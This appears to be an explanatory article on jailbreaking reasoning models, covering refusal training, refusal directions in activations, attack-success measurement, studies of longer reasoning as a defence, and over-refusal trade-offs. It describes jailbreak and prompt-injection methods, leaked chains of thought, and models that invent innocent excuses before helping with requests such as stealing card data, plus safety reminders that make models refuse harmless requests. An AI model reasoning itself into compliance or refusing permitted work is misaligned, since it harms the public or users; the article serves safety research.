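# Jailbreaking Reasoning Models, and Their Misuse for Manipulation and Persuasion

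## Reasoning models, safety training and the meaning of persuasion

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, made the type widely known, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, whose parameters anyone can download. The written steps help most with mathematics, programming and science, but they also affect how a model can be misused. A model that works through a request before answering might detect a trick that a faster model would miss, or its reasoning might lead it to comply. A model that argues well might also persuade people to believe false claims.

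### From language model to reasoning model

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and an ordinary chat model begins its answer with the first token. Such a model does better on hard problems if the prompt includes worked examples or asks it to work step by step. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, from reasoning models, which produce the steps without being asked. They describe both with the formula T, A = M(x, C), in which the model M takes a prompt x and context C and returns intermediate text T, the chain of thought, and an answer A. They write that reasoning models differ from earlier chat models in their training and very little in their architecture.

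*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1's training in detail. The researchers gave a base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct final answers in a fixed layout, without grading the steps in between. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer and began to include checks and fresh attempts, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

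This first version, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought and did poorly outside technical subjects. For R1, DeepSeek added conversational examples, more general data and a second round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that also aimed to make the model helpful and harmless. This harmlessness training came late, after the model had learned to reason through training focused on correct answers.

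Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and it grows with the length of the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy kept rising as the model used more compute. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy in mathematics rose logarithmically, so each doubling of the chain's length added roughly the same amount.

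### Why some providers hide the chain of thought

OpenAI decided to show users a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the raw text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. To monitor the model, OpenAI wanted to be able to read the chain for signs of, for instance, an attempt to manipulate the user. That works only if training has not taught the model to keep its chain of thought presentable, and without such training the chain may contain things a company would rather not publish.

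Anthropic at first did the opposite. In February 2025 it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw chain of thought visible so that users could check answers more easily and researchers could look for contradictions between the reasoning and the reply. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that attackers might study the reasoning to build better jailbreaks. It also said its own results suggested that models very often base decisions on factors that never appear in the chain, so reading it cannot establish that a model is safe.

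Anthropic has since changed its approach. According to its current developer documentation, *Thinking*, customers see a summary of the model's reasoning or, by default on the newer models, none of it. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason. Several of these models may also refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer if asked. Providers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, can't control who sees the reasoning, and as the programmer Armin Ronacher points out, these models reveal their traces. They are therefore a natural choice for studying what happens between a request and a refusal.

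### How a model comes to refuse

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In older methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or another model judge sample answers against written rules, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they approve. The model never receives the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures to the model having to infer the rules from examples and then answer immediately.

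Models with this kind of training often answer or refuse according to the user's apparent purpose. For example, if a policy forbade helping anyone damage other people's property, two users might ask how long a fern can go without water, one mentioning a holiday and the other a grudge against the flatmate who owns the fern. The model would answer the first and refuse the second, although both want the same information. The second user would get the answer by not mentioning the grudge. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that OpenAI's o3 gave full technical detail in reply to a neutrally worded request but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that sought the same facts.

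Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced with its o-series models, gives the model the text of the rules. It has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give that model safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the written policy, and record the chains of thought and answers it produces. A judge model with access to the policy discards the bad ones.
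3. They strip the policy out of the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them without having the text to hand.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model that can consult the policy scores new answers.

OpenAI had the model generate its own examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes variants in which a stronger model writes the examples for a weaker one.

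After this training, a model can write out which rule applies, and why, before it answers. On OpenAI's harder set of harmful prompts, o1-preview gave safe answers 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, its non-reasoning predecessor. It also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the gap does not measure the effect of the method alone. The method is also in some tension with OpenAI's argument for hiding the chain of thought. Its third step trains policy language into the chain, but three months earlier OpenAI had said that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain if monitoring was to work.

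For GPT-5, OpenAI built on the same method but focused on the safety of the answer rather than the request. Graders score each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A helpful but dangerous answer gets no reward and a curt refusal gets little, while a general answer without working detail can get a high reward. How the model should respond to the fern question therefore depends mostly on what the answer would make possible, although it should still refuse if the user openly states a wish to do harm. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this approach improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

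A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should have made it refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker as turning a plain harmful request into a different prompt in the hope that the model will comply. Leaving out the grudge behind a request is about the mildest example. Guo and colleagues warn that when an attack on R1 succeeds, better reasoning also makes the resulting plans more workable.

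### Directions inside a model

Some experiments examine a model's activations as well as its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent every token as the model processes text. Each list marks a point in space, so researchers can find the average position of harmful requests and of harmless ones. The arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one is an example of an activation direction, a pattern in the numbers that tracks some property.

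Suppose each request is represented by two numbers, and harmful requests average (5, 2) while harmless ones average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes them. A new request at (4, 7) is three quarters of the way from harmless to harmful, regardless of its second number. Researchers can take the same kind of measurement at successive points in a chain of thought to see whether it rises or falls.

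Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such differences for 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. To test whether the direction causes refusal or merely accompanies it, they suppressed it, and refusals of harmful requests largely disappeared. The models also refused harmless requests when the direction was added. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

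*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information, and found a different direction for each. The earlier claim of a single refusal direction was therefore too simple. Any two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. This makes a single refusal score a reasonable gauge of whether a model will refuse, but a poor guide to why it refuses.

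A model can also detect that a request is harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. A jailbreak can therefore work without disguising the request, by lowering the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high.

### Counting successful attacks

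Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that count as answered. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and its rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

Much depends on what "count as" means. In an invented example, a grader scores 100 answers to harmful requests from 1 (no help) to 5 (full help).

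| Grade | Answers | Successes if 3 or more counts | Successes if only 5 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Attack success rate** | | **14%** | **3%** |

Suppose another team tests a different model, counts only 5s, and reports 6%. The new model would look less than half as vulnerable as the first if that figure were compared with the first model's lenient 14%, even though it is twice as vulnerable when both are scored by the strict rule.

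Published attack success rates also vary with the evaluator and the cutoff. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight common evaluators judge identical answers from two Llama models. For one attack, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. Raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 on the same scores from one grader cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. One evaluator gave the older Llama a higher rate and another gave the newer one a higher rate, while a human annotator (one of the researchers) found little difference between them. Some of this variation came from errors, such as a tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs, and some from disagreement over whether failing to refuse is enough or the answer must be capable of doing damage. Of the 76 papers on attacking models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five had developed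 their own definition of harm.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report OpenAI's test of longer reasoning as a defence. They say that even human evaluators often struggled to agree on whether an answer was harmful or broke policy.

The number of tries matters at least as much as the threshold. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, in which one attack method had that many tries at each request and scored 89%, while its rival had one try and scored 31%. They also put undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Some of those requests were hardly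 harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even when everything else matches. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is (true-positive rate × a) + (false-positive rate × (1 − a)). The true-positive rate is the share of real successes the judge counts as successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time, yet a judge that is 80% accurate on each can still produce measured rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. So rates from different studies cannot be ranked. Comparisons within one study, with the same requests, tries and judge, are much safer, provided someone has checked that the judge is no worse on one model than on another.

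### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure them

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. Manipulation is the narrower category of influence that works by deceiving people or undermining their ability to decide for themselves. A chatbot can persuade a smoker to quit without manipulation by showing them accurate figures on lung disease. If it invents the figures, or exploits loneliness the smoker has confided to it, it is manipulating them, even if they quit and are glad of it. Because the difference lies in the means, measuring how far opinions moved doesn't show whether manipulation took place. Efficacy is how far a model's manipulation changes people, and propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. A model could score high on one and low on the other.

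AI-generated content can measurably change people's beliefs in experiments, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary from Inside Privacy. The size of these changes is harder to tell because researchers report it in two units.

In a typical design, participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot, and rate it again. A control group gives both ratings without having the conversation. If the chatbot group's average rises from 50 to 57 and the control group's from 50 to 52, the effect is 5 percentage points. This is an average change in agreement, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have shifted a little, or one participant in ten may have moved by 50 points while the rest did not move.

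Other researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. This lets them compare results from scales of different lengths, but the same shift looks bigger when participants answer more alike. An effect of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, and 0.5 if it is 10. Neither points nor standard deviations measure whether a change lasts or whether people act on it.

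Persuasion is both a way to jailbreak models and something people can use models for. An attacker, human or machine, can argue with a model, reassure it or supply an innocent-sounding purpose until it stops refusing. Where refusal depends on the user's apparent intent, a plausible story may be enough. A model that does not refuse can then persuade people on behalf of whoever is using it. Safety training has particular trouble with this because most requests for persuasive writing are legitimate, and a harmful request can look the same. For example, a charity and a swindler might ask for the same moving letter to a lonely stranger.

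## OpenAI's test of longer reasoning as a defence

Developers usually harden a model against jailbreaks by adversarial training, which means attacking the model and training it to respond properly. This requires knowing roughly what the attacks will look like. Zaremba and colleagues compare it to whack-a-mole, because attackers find new attacks as developers train against the known ones. Building bigger models had not helped much either. In January 2025 the team reported that OpenAI's reasoning models became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer, without any training against the attacks in question or any warning that an attack was coming.

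Longer reasoning would be a convenient defence because it tends to make a model better at ordinary work, whereas hardening often makes it worse. A provider can also have the model reason for longer when the stakes are high. Later experiments have confirmed that longer reasoning helps against some kinds of attack, but the evidence is much weaker for harmful requests, which are the main focus of safety training.

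### How the experiment worked

The team tested o1-preview and o1-mini, the first two reasoning models OpenAI released. They asked each model for different amounts of reasoning, and separately varied how hard the attacker tried. For each combination, they sampled many answers and measured the share in which the attack succeeded.

Most of the tasks were deliberately artificial. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and had instructions to ignore any text inside a marked passage. The attacker could write anything in that passage, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Wrong answers to these problems are harmless, but it is always clear whether the attack worked.

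Other tasks were closer to real use. In one, the model answered a factual question using a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The team also used a set of OpenAI's own unambiguous rules, some image-classification tasks, and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark for jailbreaks.

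The attacker's effort meant something different for each kind of attack:

| Attack | What the researchers increased |
|---|---|
| Filling the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour | Length of the examples |
| A second AI model that revises its attack after each failure | Number of attempts, up to 25 |
| Instructions planted on a web page | Number of planted instructions |
| Input vectors optimized with access to the model's parameters | Number of vectors or optimization steps |

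Customers can't normally feed a model optimized vectors, so that attack served as something like a worst case.

### Clear rules and realistic requests

On the mathematics problems, attackers who tried harder succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the success rate rose before it fell, apparently because a model that reasoned very little could not carry out the attacker's instructions.

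Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough. Longer reasoning even helped against optimized vectors in nearly all the tasks, although an attacker using enough vectors could still defeat the model at the levels of reasoning the team tried.

The team first combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers to each request. By this measure, more reasoning almost always made the models safer. The team then had a second AI model rewrite the requests freely and try again after each failure. Extra reasoning made little difference against this attacker, which got a relevant answer within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

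Longer reasoning helped against human attackers, roughly doubling the attempts they needed, but it did not bring their success rate close to zero. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels differed little, at 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at levels other than the one that had produced them, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each level had only 20 successful prompts, so the smaller differences mean little.

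### Why ambiguity matters

The second AI model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent from the request, leaving a more general question that o1 often answered. The automatic grader compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted the attack as a success if the answer was relevant. But OpenAI's policy may have allowed o1 to answer the general question, in which case reasoning about the policy for longer would not make it refuse.

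Zaremba and colleagues read some of the supposedly harmful answers and found nothing illegal in them, so they attribute the flat result to a mismatch between the grader and the policy. This explanation is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the results, and the experiment did not separate harmless answers from real failures. Even if they are right, the answers may still have been useful to a malicious user.

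The researchers list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can tell the parts of its input apart, such as a user's instructions and the text of a web page.
2. There are rules that specify what it may do and how to resolve conflicts.
3. It knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to a particular case, including cases unlike anything in its training.

They claim that longer reasoning helps to meet only the fourth condition, and only partly. They compare this to a legal system, where a judge with more time may apply a clear law more reliably but can't close a loophole in it. In the mathematics tasks, they had met the first three conditions themselves by marking off the untrusted passage and stating a simple rule in the prompt. For harmful requests, the model had to rely on its memory of OpenAI's policies, which leave a good deal to judgement.

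Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. The team found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so easier to attack, though it mostly failed on o1-preview. Providers can at least watch for suspiciously short chains of thought. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the longest 5% of chains than in chains of median length, an early sign that very long reasoning can weaken a model's defences. More reasoning therefore helps on average but may not help in a given case.

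### When the attacker can read the chain of thought

OpenAI hid the chain of thought of both o1 models and judged them by their final answers. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, asked what would happen if the attacker could also read the chain. They used 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from families including DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi. They varied the chain's length from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at a set budget or prompting the model to continue.

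The open models behaved much like o1 when judged only by their final answers. As QwQ-32B's reasoning budget grew, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions, a kind of attack OpenAI had not tested, rose from around 60% to 80%. In both cases the prompt explicitly told the model what to protect or ignore, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped the models notice and follow those directions.

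Harmful requests were again the exception. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 or 16,000 tokens for reasoning, and the other models' refusal rates also changed little. Like OpenAI, Wu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is the reason. But their test set includes requests about malware, and one of their examples asks for simple steps to rob a bank, which is hardly ambiguous. Another possibility is that refusal was largely determined before the extra reasoning began.

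More reasoning does not always make models safer, even on clear-cut problems. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that as models reasoned more deeply, they answered ordinary mathematics and logic problems more accurately, but altering the input did more damage. Those tests did not involve harmful requests, so they are more relevant to OpenAI's arithmetic results than to refusal.

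The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the chain of thought instead of the final answer, counting any unsafe material in it as a failure. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. Against planted instructions, a 14-billion-parameter R1 model's score fell from about 90% at 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%. Scores on harmful requests fell less, by 20% to 40% across the models.

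The explanation is mostly a matter of probability. Suppose that each new token carries at least some small chance p of being unsafe, whatever the model has written so far. By the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, the probability that unsafe material appears somewhere in a chain of L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in ten thousand, the result is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. Real models may not follow this calculation. For instance, after a model's reasoning reaches a decision to refuse, its next sentence is probably less likely to contain something dangerous.

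A weaker version of the argument holds without any assumption about p. Anything unsafe in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000, so lengthening a chain cannot reduce the chance that it contains something unsafe. The direction of the result is therefore unsurprising, and the experiments are useful mainly because they show how large the effect can be.

How much a badly scoring chain of thought matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually wants the model to act on them, so the attack fails if the model considers the instructions in its chain and then rejects them. But a secret key has leaked as soon as it appears in a visible chain. A harmful request is more like the secret key, because the chain may include details that the final answer withholds. This gives providers another reason to hide the chain, though hiding it doesn't help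 with open-weight models.

Hiding the chain doesn't remove all the danger. Some models can now call outside tools while reasoning, so an unsafe step may have consequences before the final answer. Wu and colleagues imitated this by telling open models that they could make such calls. A Phi model avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens, but in about 87% with a budget of 8,000. The tools were simulated, so this is weak evidence of what a real system would do. Hidden chains can also leak. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made o1-preview and o1-mini each reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

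### Does reasoning help only models that are already robust?

In OpenAI's experiment, extra reasoning helped much less against manipulated images than against text attacks. When the researchers gave a version of o1 images subtly altered to fool image-recognition systems, extra reasoning cut the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this difference in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*.

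The "robustness from inference compute hypothesis" holds that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. On this view, a rule such as "ignore small changes to the image" is useful only if the model can still make sense of the image. A model that copes fairly well with the attack can use the extra reasoning to correct itself, but one that is thoroughly confused may reason at length about an object that isn't there.

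To test this, the researchers compared three related vision-language models, which take both images and text. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. When the models reasoned step by step about altered images, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Some | 56.0% | 65.5% |
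| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The gains get larger down the table, as the hypothesis predicts, but the test used only 200 images. McDonald and colleagues note that only the second and third gains passed their threshold for statistical significance, but this does not establish that the gains differ from each other. Two much larger models without this kind of hardening also gained little, which is evidence against size as the explanation.

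In a second experiment, which gave a clearer result, the researchers increased computation by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt, and counted how many steps an automated attacker needed to fool the model. Five repetitions raised the average from 25.4 steps to 63.2 for the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the least robust. When the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, the model with a little adversarial training also benefited. They also tested a reasoning model that had gained little from thousands of extra tokens. Longer reasoning improved its results significantly after they hardened the part that processes images.

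All of this evidence concerns images, and repeating an instruction is not the same as reasoning, so it doesn't establish anything about harmful requests. But if the hypothesis carries over to text, OpenAI's contrast between longer reasoning and adversarial training was misleading, because developers would need the training to get much benefit from the reasoning.

### The Princeton study

None of these experiments tested whether reasoning changes a model's decision about a harmful request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), from Princeton University, tested this and found that it mostly doesn't.

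The researchers studied four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The test set had 2,500 harmful prompts (2,000 jailbreaks and 500 from a benchmark on national security and public safety) and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which looked suspicious. They chose difficult prompts because the models already did well on most of the standard ones. Four automatic classifiers judged each final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

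#### Predicting refusal from the first token

The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether the model's final answer would be a refusal. The probe used only the activations at the first token of the chain of thought, before the model had written any visible reasoning.

They measured the probe's success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model went on to refuse than to a randomly chosen one that it went on to answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the probe scores three refused prompts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answered prompts at 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a refused and an answered prompt, the refused prompt has the higher score in five, so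 the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The Princeton probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. The first word alone barely predicted refusal, so the models were not simply opening with "Sorry" whenever they were going to refuse. The signal was weak while a model read most of the prompt and became much stronger near the end, just before the reasoning began.

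A predictable decision can still change. Some prompts are easy, and it isn't a flaw for a model to recognize an obviously dangerous request at once. The probe is also wrong in 12% to 24% of cases, so the reasoning could still affect the decision.

#### Following the decision through the chain

To see whether it did matter, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought for each prompt and cut them off at various points. From each point they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

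4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin toss, the average for groups of eight would be 0.875. The researchers found averages below 0.2 after only the first fifth of the chain, and lower still after that. For comparison, a refusal rate of 5% or 95% gives 0.19. The outcome was therefore rarely in doubt once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning. The measure has one blind spot, which is that it would miss a later shift that moved all eight answers in the same direction.

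Another test compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each mode. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Reasoning made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more willing to answer, so they refused fewer harmless prompts but complied with more harmful ones. It made GPT-OSS more cautious, so it refused more prompts of both kinds. Reasoning did not reduce both attack success and over-refusal in any model. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped made little further difference.

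The chains of thought, however, often seemed to show a model changing its mind. It might raise a safety concern and then argue for complying, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues had three other AI models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and found at least one change of direction in 15% to 34% of chains. They then sampled 100 final answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters took place when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the model was usually not hesitating when it appeared to be.

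When a change had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. So these models can deliberate about safety in a way that affects their answers, but they rarely do.

#### Defences that mostly add caution

Several published defences try to make a model think harder about safety. Ri and colleagues tested nine of them. Three add something to the reasoning as it happens, and six retrain the model. One of the simplest, SafePath, puts a short safety reminder at the start of the chain of thought. In the version that needs no retraining, it had these effects:

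| Model | Attack success rate | With the reminder | Over-refusal rate | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

The rates are high because the prompts are hard. On one older set of plain harmful requests, even Qwen complied only 12% of the time. Every model became safer with harmful prompts but less useful with harmless ones, and Phi ended up refusing nearly three quarters of those.

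Retraining usually had a bigger effect, with the same drawback. ThinkSafe cut Qwen's attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1, another retraining method, had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS, lowering its over-refusal rate from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising its attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7%. None of the nine defences improved both rates for any of the four models.

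*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different model and test, in which the model has to piece together a harmful aim from scattered fragments. Two safety-trained versions of a small R1 model handled these cases better than the original, but they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts in a standard test, compared with 1.6% for the original.

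#### What the study leaves open

The Princeton and OpenAI tests used very different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Spotting an untrusted passage and then multiplying two numbers takes work, and more time helps a model do it. Refusing may be closer to recognizing something. Ri and colleagues cite research in which a model's final answer could often be read from its activations at the start for easy reasoning problems, but much less so for hard ones. Their own findings could mean that these models treat safety as an easy problem even when it isn't.

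The largest closed models may not behave in the same way. The four main models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same early signal, but that is the only result reported for it. Outsiders can't repeat the probe on a closed model because they have no access to its activations. Training matters as well as size, since some models lose much of their tendency to refuse after training on mathematics alone. The paper cites earlier work in which larger models remained unreliable. That is a reason not to count on scale to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that reasoning has as little effect in those models.

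The study also provides little evidence about the value of deliberative alignment as a training method. Training a model to reason about safety rules may improve its immediate reaction to a request, which could make the training worthwhile even if reasoning at answer time contributed very little.

### Evidence from current models

OpenAI still presents reasoning as part of its defence. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reasoning allows its models to follow specific policies and better resist attempts to get round them. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks meant to obtain help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

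OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the previous models while refusing fewer harmless ones. None of the models or defences in the Princeton study improved on both measures. The trade-off between caution and usefulness is evidently not inevitable, at least for a developer with OpenAI's resources.

The role of reasoning is less clear, because OpenAI attributes the gain in robustness to new training. For prompt injection, this included adversarial training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra refused at high rates on these tests, and did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns. Comparisons with the older models on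 the fixed tests need some care, because OpenAI had built the prompts specifically to defeat those models.

Astra also improved on prompt injection, the area where longer reasoning had looked most promising. In OpenAI's internal test, it resisted 99.79% of injection attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan ran a tougher outside test with 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

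In 2025 OpenAI's researchers stressed that they had used no adversarial training. By 2026 the company was crediting adversarial training for its most robust model. This fits the idea that reasoning and adversarial training work best together, but it doesn't confirm it, because the jailbreak results don't compare Astra with a version that had the same training but reasoned less. OpenAI could make this comparison by repeating the o1 experiment on Astra, running the same attacks at several levels of reasoning and counting unnecessary refusals at each.

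## Models that reason themselves out of refusing

Many open-weight reasoning models begin as chat models that refuse harmful requests. Developers then train them on worked solutions to mathematics, science or programming problems, often without safety examples. Although this material is harmless, the resulting models answer many requests that the original chat models would have refused. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that such models often write an invented, innocent reason for the request before they comply.

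The main tests used openly harmful requests, without any attempt to trick the models. The models themselves generated the kind of excuse that attackers use as a persuasion tactic. Yong and Bach of Brown University call this self-jailbreaking.

### How much safety the training removes

Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen, Llama and Phi models. One of them, s1.1-7B, was trained to reason on only 1,000 examples. Each model received the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and GPT-5 scored the final answers from 1 to 5. Attack success rates rose from below 5% in the original models to between 60% and 95% after reasoning training.

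These rates count every answer that scored above 1, including mostly unhelpful answers with a single useful detail. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, put the same requests to s1.1-7B and its parent model but used a different judge, Llama Guard. They found unsafe answers to 5.4% of requests before reasoning training and 62.0% after it, while Yong and Bach report 80.2% for the same reasoning model. The exact rate depends on the test, but the loss of safety is very large in both tests.

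Yong and Bach also limited each chain of thought to 500 tokens, so they could not see whether a model would have reconsidered later. And all nine models are small compared with commercial systems.

Some newer models lose much less safety when they are trained to reason. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, which were developed from the same base model. On one set of harmful requests, 3.9% of the chat version's answers and 7.6% of the reasoning version's were unsafe. On another set, the figures were 9.8% and 15.3%. The two versions also differ in their other training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. On the same two sets, three commercial models gave unsafe answers 2.5% to 5.5% of the time.

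### Excuses in the chain of thought

In one of Yong and Bach's examples, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model's reasoning first flags this as a problem, then raises the possibility that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggests this, and the model goes on to help.

Other chains of thought treat the request as hypothetical, fictional or educational. Some mention a possible benefit of answering or a possible legal exception. Yong and Bach searched the public training data for s1.1 and found none of the phrases that commonly introduce these excuses, such as "maybe the user", so the models had not simply copied the habit from their reasoning examples.

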